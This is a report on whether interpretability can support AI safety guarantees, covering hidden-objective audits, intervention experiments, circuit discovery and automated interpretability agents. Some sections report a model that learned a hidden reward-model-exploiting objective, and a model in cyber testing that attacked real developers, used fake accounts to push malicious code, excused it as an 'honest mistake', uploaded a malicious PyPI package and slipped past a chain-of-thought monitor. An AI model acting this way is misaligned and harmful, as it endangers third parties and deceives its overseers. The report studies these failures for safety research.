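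DeepMind's team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, while Lindsey mostly describes what safety work needs now. Neither says full understanding is impossible. Still, the update came less than a month before 2027, Amodei's target year for reliably detecting most problems in models. The team's work on monitoring and investigations also aims to find problems rather than rule them out.

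### Finding a planted objective

The best-known test of whether researchers can find a hidden goal is the Anthropic experiment that Amodei cited, which Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

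Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data and did not find the objective.

Google DeepMind regards the audit as a good proxy task because it directly tests whether people can work out what is happening inside a model. The audit shows that they can sometimes recover an objective that a model does not openly reveal. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Four teams is also a small sample. Even if their attempts had been independent trials of a single method, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

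### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five.

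In the worst case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model tried permitted methods and failed, then submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer was not involved in the test. It used fake accounts to push for the code's approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The developer never approved it, and the investigators found no real harm.

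According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), in August AISI did not know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI made a lot of progress on this question without interpretability, even though it looks like a question for interpretability. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

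Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day in October, and Lindsey names it among the investigations the interpretability team has invested in. Anthropic's September assessment of four other incidents is the best comparison for seeing how much internal evidence can contribute. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value, and later said that it should not have.

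Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's view was behavioural. The investigators restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators then showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Internal analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. This supports the conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased but does not settle what the model believed. Anthropic also looked for a cause in the model's training and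 found no single one.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people. In these cases, the internal evidence did not have to convince people on its own, because the model's actions were also on record.

Evidence from the model's internals had also given a partial warning. Anthropic's general assessment of Mythos 5 noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Yet the September assessment acknowledges that pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment of this severity. The analyses had identified the right kind of behaviour but had not established how severe it could become.

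The PyPI incident also supports Nanda's argument for layers of safeguards that fail in different ways. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads chains of thought missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might not make the same mistake, though Anthropic has not shown that one would have caught this case.

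Newer Claude models behave better in replays of the AISI scenario, but the reason is uncertain. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Suppressing test awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could help distinguish between these explanations.

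### Usefulness now and guarantees later

Defenders of ambitious work can accept nearly all of this. The usefulness of partial understanding today does not imply that fuller understanding is unattainable, and DeepMind's team does not claim otherwise. The team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment, and it calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. Its choice also depends on wanting results within about ten years, with extra weight on the possibility that very advanced AI arrives within two to five. A researcher with more time could accept the same evidence and choose differently.

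A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can plan important discoveries this way, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's uses before inventing it. The team replies that the critic may be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but too many already prefer to. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if every project has to beat simpler methods on some metric, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. If so, a lack of progress towards guarantees over the next few years would be weak evidence that they are impossible, since fewer people would be trying to produce them.

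These replies leave guarantees possible but don't make them much more likely. A more substantive reply is that understanding 99% or 99.99% of a model, as in Nanda's question, may be the wrong target. A fairly small explanation could be enough if Greenspan and colleagues can get the limits they want on the details it omits. DeepMind's team could neither eliminate nor interpret the errors in its sparse autoencoders, which suggests that such limits will be hard to get.

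## Whether intervention experiments reveal the true mechanism

Most approaches to a safety guarantee depend on knowing how a network works, and researchers learn much of this from interventions, in which they replace a component's activation and observe the result. Interventions are easy to run but hard to interpret, because the result depends on the component, the replacement value, and how later parts of the network respond to the change.

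There are also far too many possible experiments for a person to run and keep in mind. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads. Ablating them one at a time on a single prompt takes 144 experiments, but ablating every pair takes 10,296 and every group of three takes 487,344. The larger groups matter because ablating one head at a time can be badly misleading.

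### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose a network answers "yes" if signal A or signal B is on. Each signal is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the network computes the score

$$s = A + B - 0.5$$

and answers "yes" when $s$ is positive. With both signals on, the score is 1.5. Removing either signal alone lowers it to 0.5, so the answer is still "yes" and neither signal seems to matter. Removing both changes the answer to "no".

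This conclusion depends on the metric. Removing A has no effect on the answer, but it removes two thirds of the evidence for "yes" as measured by the score.

The replacement value can matter just as much. Now suppose that A is on, B is off, and A is on in 80% of the reference inputs that supply replacement values. The original score is 0.5.

| Replacement for A | New score | Effect on the answer |
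|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.5 | Changes to "no" |
| The average, 0.8 | 0.3 | None |
| A's value on a random reference input | 0.5 or −0.5 | Changes in 20% of draws |

So A looks essential, irrelevant or occasionally important depending on the row, even though every row uses the same network and input. The result also depends on the reference inputs. If A were on in only 20% of them, the average would be 0.2, the score would be −0.3, and the second row would lead to the same conclusion as the first.

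### Self-repair in language models

Language models show something similar. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and by how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should usually be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. The two measures were also poorly correlated outside the late layers.

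This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the preferred answer than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation, called the "Hydra effect", was only partial on average. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

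The replacement value also mattered here. For each ablation, the team used the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. On average, these removed the layer's direct contribution, as intended, but results varied a lot between individual replacements.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of self-repair to a rescaling step rather than a backup. The network divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the division amplifies whatever is left. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), only the first number adds to the right answer's logit, and one head supplies 3 of the 6. The stream's length is 10, so the first number becomes 0.6 after rescaling. Removing the head leaves (3, 8), which has a length of about 8.5, so the first number becomes about 0.35 instead of the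 0.3 it would be if the length had stayed at 10.

Rushing and Nanda confirmed the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by ablating a head in the last attention layer, where only the rescaling could compensate for the loss. They also found self-repair so noisy that it is extremely difficult to summarise in one number for a given head.

Self-repair makes ablation results less reliable as evidence for a safety case. If an investigator ablates a head in the email agent and the agent still leaks passwords, that head may be the main cause of the leaks in the intact agent. If the leaks stop, a backup may take over on prompts that the investigator did not try.

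### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Even without self-repair, an intervention can fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit from this network as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to describe the neurons in those 85 circuits as logic gates and found 45,543, or about 536 per circuit.

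This ambiguity arises partly because somebody has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0 counts as true, but an AND gate if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The team tested two candidate algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways to match them to its neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so even a perfect score on this demanding test did not determine which one the network used.

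As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. But idle connections don't explain how two different algorithms both passed. More encouragingly, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models do a huge number of things at once, so they may also have fewer alternative explanations. Nobody can list all their circuits to check, and researchers already dispute some published labels for attention heads. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects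 the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

Intervention experiments can also leave it unclear where a network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this ambiguity can remain even when the network and a simple model agree exactly under matching interventions.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The number of explanations that pass depends on how freely researchers can match activations to variables. Since networks often spread a variable over many neurons, researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activation $h$ as a new list of numbers. They compute $\phi(h)$ for two inputs, swap some entries, and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ before the network continues. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains $\phi$ so that the swaps have the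 effects the simple model predicts. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations, which assumes that the network stores variables along straight lines.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
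- The network solves the task.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.

These assumptions are reasonable for language models, though the last two may not hold exactly. They make the theorem easier to understand. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can act as a lookup table that converts each combination of these activations into one that yields the desired answer. In that case $\phi$ itself carries out the algorithm's computation, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network computes the answer.

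Training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used stories such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. The largest model they used, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a large enough map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before the model's training started.

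The "dilemma" is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in more complicated ways, while unrestricted maps can find anything. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's ability more closely, which suggests they measure something real. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this intuition formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

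In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the match in principle gives a researcher control over the network. But they argue that not every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases.

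One example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relationship (both pairs contain matching items, or neither does). If the child has learned to compare the relationships, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, that explanation was wrong, or at least too general.

The non-linear maps did badly on a test like this, with low accuracy when the test stories used names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Prediction is therefore a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it still tests only a sample of cases.

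### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps does not fully solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can appear to reveal a variable that the network does not use. They trained a map on a rule that no competent English model follows: a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one, as in "the woman are".

A small example shows how the rule can pass anyway. Let an activation consist of two numbers, $g$ for gender (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman) and $n$ for grammatical number. The network ignores $g$ and uses a plural verb only if $n$ is positive. Every subject is singular, so $n = -1$. Now choose the linear map

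$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 3g,$$

which converts back as $g = z_1$ and $n = z_2 + 3z_1$. For a sentence about a man, $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 2$. Swapping in $z_1 = +1$ from a sentence about a woman gives $n = 2 + 3 = 5$, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives $n = -4 - 3 = -7$, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the absurd rule, but only because the map has connected gender to grammatical number. In the network itself they are unrelated.

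Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that it can arise whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and they proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the gender rule appear to work.

That rule is implausible, but the second example is easier to believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a model might plausibly have a variable for this. If it does, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the answer as expected.

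The map was probably a parasite. The model normally gets 99.1% of these additions right, and it still got 98.8% right after the team deleted the two directions that the map used. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, losing the real carry variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The team acknowledges that self-repair keeps this result from being conclusive, and the model may also represent the carry non-linearly. But a high score under intervention alone would have supported the wrong conclusion.

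### States the network never reaches by itself

Swapping part of an activation can also create a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example in which natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its centre. They show that swapping single coordinates can produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that activations differed from natural ones under three common kinds of intervention on real models, including those that use sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

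Many of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the part that changed. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example is a network with three hidden units that answers "class A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. One of the units computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. This unit outputs zero for all four. A common kind of patch takes the average activation for A minus the average for B and adds the difference to an activation from B. Here the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A.

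After the patch, the whole score of 0.5 comes from a unit that no natural activation turns on, and the other two units give zero. An experimenter might still wrongly conclude that the patch had shown how the network recognises A.

A patch can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts but produces an unrelated third class in others. Finding every such case would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

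Their remedy is to train the alignment map to keep patched activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The training process then penalises the patched activation $\hat{h}$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}}),$$

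where the first term measures distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of the gap from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

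Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. Smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out. The penalty also discourages harmless departures, which they have no general way to distinguish from harmful ones. The penalty might also miss some parasite features, because a swap can produce an activation that is natural for other inputs. In the gender example, a positive $n$ is normal when the subject is plural.

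A safety researcher also cannot simply dismiss a hidden pathway as an artefact. "Natural" in these experiments means typical of the collected inputs, and an attacker may find an input that activates the pathway without patching.

### Stricter tests

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing to make these experiments more rigorous. Any explanation of a network implies that certain differences between inputs shouldn't matter to certain components. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. Components that should be irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. Researchers then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

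The network with signals A and B shows why causal scrubbing can be stricter than ablation. Suppose the two signals are always on together or off together, each half of the time, and someone claims that only A matters. Setting B to zero never changes an answer, which seems to support the claim. Causal scrubbing instead replaces B with its value on a random input. When both signals should be off, B is now on half the time, which makes the network wrongly answer "yes". The network is wrong on 25% of inputs overall, so the claim fails.

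Passing is less informative. An explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no replacements, so it passes automatically while explaining nothing.

McGrath and colleagues later took their random replacements from causal scrubbing and learned how noisy such replacements can be. Geiger, Harding and Icard class these replacements as a form of interchange intervention. Grant and colleagues include causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create unnatural activations, so a drop in performance may partly reflect those activations rather than a mistake in the explanation.

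In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour depends on the circuit and not on the rest of the model, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Some of the tests compare a circuit with random circuits, since a large enough piece of a network may do well whatever it contains. When the team tested six circuits from earlier research, the circuits that people had built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

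Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Their title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They call for researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

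An easy check is to run the same method on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues did this and showed that, with non-linear maps, the method can match an algorithm to a network that hasn't learned it. However, a circuit that passes intervention tests on the sampled inputs can still fail when those inputs change slightly.

### Whether a guarantee needs the true mechanism

A guarantee may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations to classical mechanics, which has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian form. The two forms use different quantities but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Similarly, if someone proves that an explanation gives the same output as the network for every input in a set, a guarantee about those outputs holds even if many other explanations would also work.

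Suppose an email agent refuses in every test to send passwords outside the company, and two explanations fit the results equally well. One is that the agent checks the recipient's address. The other is that it checks whether the recipient's name belongs to a colleague. Both make the same predictions until an outsider writes under a colleague's name, so testing more ordinary emails would not show which is right. A guarantee for every case must include this one, so the developer needs to know which explanation is right about it, but not exactly how the agent reads an address.

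Claims about what happens inside a network are more sensitive to the choice of explanation. One idea for ruling out deception was to show that no deception feature takes part in the circuits that produce an agent's reports. If two circuits reproduce the reports equally well and only one contains such a feature, it is unclear whether the claim is true. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by claiming instead that no change to the feature, within a stated range, ever alters a report. That claim does not depend on the choice of circuit, but it must hold for every input and every value in the range, which interventions on a sample cannot establish.

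Knowing the true mechanism also matters more when a model changes. Two explanations can agree on everything a network does today but imply different behaviour after further training, which is one reason Geiger, Harding and Icard give for wanting more than a successful match. A proof about the old weights would not apply to the new ones, so developers would have to prove the property again, and an explanation that only happened to fit the old network might be of little help.

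## Whether automated causal reasoning can interpret the experiments

Computers can run thousands of interventions overnight, but for a long time people had to choose the interventions and interpret the results. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, found interpreting causal evidence "remarkably difficult" even for toy agents, and thought it unclear how to automate the process. Researchers have since automated most of the steps, but not yet reliably enough to support a safety guarantee.

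### A reasoning engine for toy agents

Déletang's team at DeepMind studied agents that move around small grid worlds. The team's simulator could rewind a run, change one detail and let the agent continue. An analyst wrote down which variables might cause which, and a program called the causal reasoning engine worked out what the recorded runs implied.

In one case, two agents had learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, and both succeeded more than 98% of the time. But during agent A's training the type of floor had always given away the reward's location, so A might have been following the floor. The team moved the reward without changing the floor. Agent B still reached it 99.6% of the time, while A's success fell to about 50%. The engine calculates such figures with

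$$P(T=\text{left}\mid do(R=\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T=\text{left}\mid F=f,\,R=\text{left})\,P(F=f),$$

where $T$ is the end the agent chooses, $R$ is the reward's location and $F$ is the floor. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the reward's location instead of just observing it. If A always follows the floor, the first probability on the right is 1 for one floor and 0 for the other. Each floor occurs half the time, so the answer is 0.5. Observation alone would give 1, because in the undisturbed maze a reward on the left always comes with the same floor.

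Another agent had no internal memory, but at least 97% of the time it solved a task that seemed to need memory. It saw a cue at the start, walked along the wall on the matching side, and turned that way at the end, so its position recorded which cue it had seen. When the team moved it to the opposite wall, it reached the reward in 11% of runs after one cue and in fewer than 1% after the other.

A third experiment is less decisive. Two agents step left or right at the same moment, and one of them copies the other about nine times in ten. To find out which one leads, the team forced the red agent to step left. The engine started with a 50% probability that blue was the leader. This rose to 82% if blue stepped right and fell to 36% if blue also stepped left.

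The engine automated only the deduction. People still chose the variables, suspected that the floor mattered and thought of pushing the agent. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot in a small maze and that a hidden cause would usually be harder to find. In a language model, the candidate causes may be thousands of attention heads or millions of features, and an engine can analyze only the variables it is given. The team also didn't calculate the uncertainty of its estimates, and warned that this could make failures look rarer than they are.

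### Finding circuits by algorithm

The next step was to let a program choose the components. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, prunes a network's connections one at a time, starting from the output. It needs at least one experiment per connection, so it is slow on large models.

Edge attribution patching replaces those experiments with an estimate. If $L$ is the measure of behaviour, $e$ is what a connection carries and $e'$ is what it would carry after a patch, then

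$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e'-e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the slope $\partial L/\partial e$ for every connection. Multiplying the slope by the change in $e$ estimates a patch's effect, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the two values of $e$. Suppose $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(e-1)$ and a patch changes $e$ from 0.5 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two values. Here the average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change of 1.5 gives the correct effect of 1. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats EAP-IG as the best circuit-finding method based on interventions.

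A program might also learn to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a small artificial system that disturbs its own components, records the effects and trains a model to predict those of other disturbances. As the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. The system identified components that back each other up but did not reliably find those that matter only in combination.

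### Why the best circuit may be out of reach

Even with faster estimates, the number of possible circuits remains a more basic difficulty. A network with 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any algorithm could avoid searching through most of the possible circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are also part of every transformer.

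They proved that deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or when a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one is acceptable.

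A proposed answer is at least easy to check in this case, because a computer can count the neurons and run the circuit. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, checking becomes hard too, because there are usually far too many inputs to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder, and think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere. A claim that an agent never does something also covers every input, so it is the harder kind to check.

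More modest questions can be easy to answer. Suppose we only want a circuit that works on one input, and one neuron that the circuit needs. The whole network works and an empty circuit doesn't, so if we delete neurons one at a time, some deletion must be the first to break the behaviour. The circuit just before that deletion works and needs the neuron deleted next, and finding it takes at most one test per neuron. ACDC does something similar, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains both its successes and its failures. The circuit ACDC returns may contain many unnecessary parts and may not work on other inputs.

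Checking for self-repair is also feasible only when the group of neurons is small. It is hard in general to determine whether a network's answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a group, but twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and a computer can try removing each subset on a given input.

These results concern the worst case, so the networks people train could be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. The same worst case applies to a language model that guesses circuits as to any other program, but its guesses could still be useful where they are easy to check.

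### Explanations written by a language model

ACDC and its successors find the parts of a circuit, but a person still has to say what each part does. For sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features, researchers have used language models for this since 2023. One model reads the texts that most activate a feature and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the explanation's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

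Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what a high score means. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A random copy can't do anything useful with language, but in many settings its features scored about as well as those of the trained model. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word had a different random representation each time it appeared. (In the smallest models the random copies did score lower.)

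The explanations of the random networks could still be accurate. A random network turns the word "bank" into much the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a "bank" feature and a language model can describe it correctly. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. An accurate description of when a feature is active may therefore reveal nothing about what the network learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

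### The Oxford standard

A description that fits the activations needs a causal test. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 Oxford research agenda by Barez, sets a standard for automating one. In its main example, a doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery. The investigating agent finds a neuron that responds to "patient age 72". The neuron might represent age, medical risk or large numbers.

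Under the agenda, the agent has to state these hypotheses and choose inputs that can distinguish between them, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. Before changing the model, it also has to predict the side effects. If the neuron represents risk and the agent deletes it as an "age" neuron, the model will also lose legitimate medical reasoning. After the change, the agent checks whether the bias has returned by another route, such as the date of birth. Barez proposes to evaluate the system on models with planted backdoors and biases, without telling it what to look for.

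The agenda has eight research questions and no results yet. An intervention can fix a problem even if the agent has not located the right component, although Barez writes that a fix shows it has. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features that changed outputs as intended, even though the networks did not use them in normal operation. Predicted side effects are a better test, because a wrong explanation would have to get those right too.

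The other idea uses an "investigator" model that reads activations and answers questions about them. To stop hair colour from influencing a diagnosis, the system could adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour has an influence. It would then ask the same investigator the same question on test cases. Another "no" might only mean that the medical model had learned to produce activations that the investigator misreads, much as Amodei feared that a model might learn to pass a brain scan. The agenda's behavioural tests would catch some of these cases.

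### Agents that explain circuits

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how well current agents carry out this kind of causal testing. They needed circuits with known answers, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs and then retrained so that the weights looked natural while each part kept its original job. Khan and colleagues labelled each of the 163 components with one of five roles and a short description.

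Their agent, HYVE, receives a circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs, and studies one component at a time:

1. It observes. It writes and runs code to look at the component's activations or attention patterns.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It validates. It plans an intervention, states which result would refute the hypothesis, runs the code and decides whether the hypothesis survives.

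If the hypothesis fails, the agent goes back to the second step with a record of the failure. It gets up to three rounds, and after that it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative answer.

One circuit calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "c, x, a", the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE found that the activations of the first MLP layer differed between "x" and other tokens, and proposed that the layer detects "x". HYVE then swapped these activations between the two kinds of token, and the outputs changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

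The team ran HYVE with four language models. Description quality is scored from 0 to 1. For a sample of 17 components, people also rated the soundness of the test plans from 0 to 2.

| Language model | Correct roles | Description quality | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
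| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always guessed that role would score 44%. The best descriptions averaged only slightly above "partially correct".

The three stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. On the sample of 17 components, they almost always proposed a hypothesis that their observations supported. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of simple mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often covered only part of the hypothesis. In one case, an agent claimed that a layer detected spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that did not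 check for this combining.

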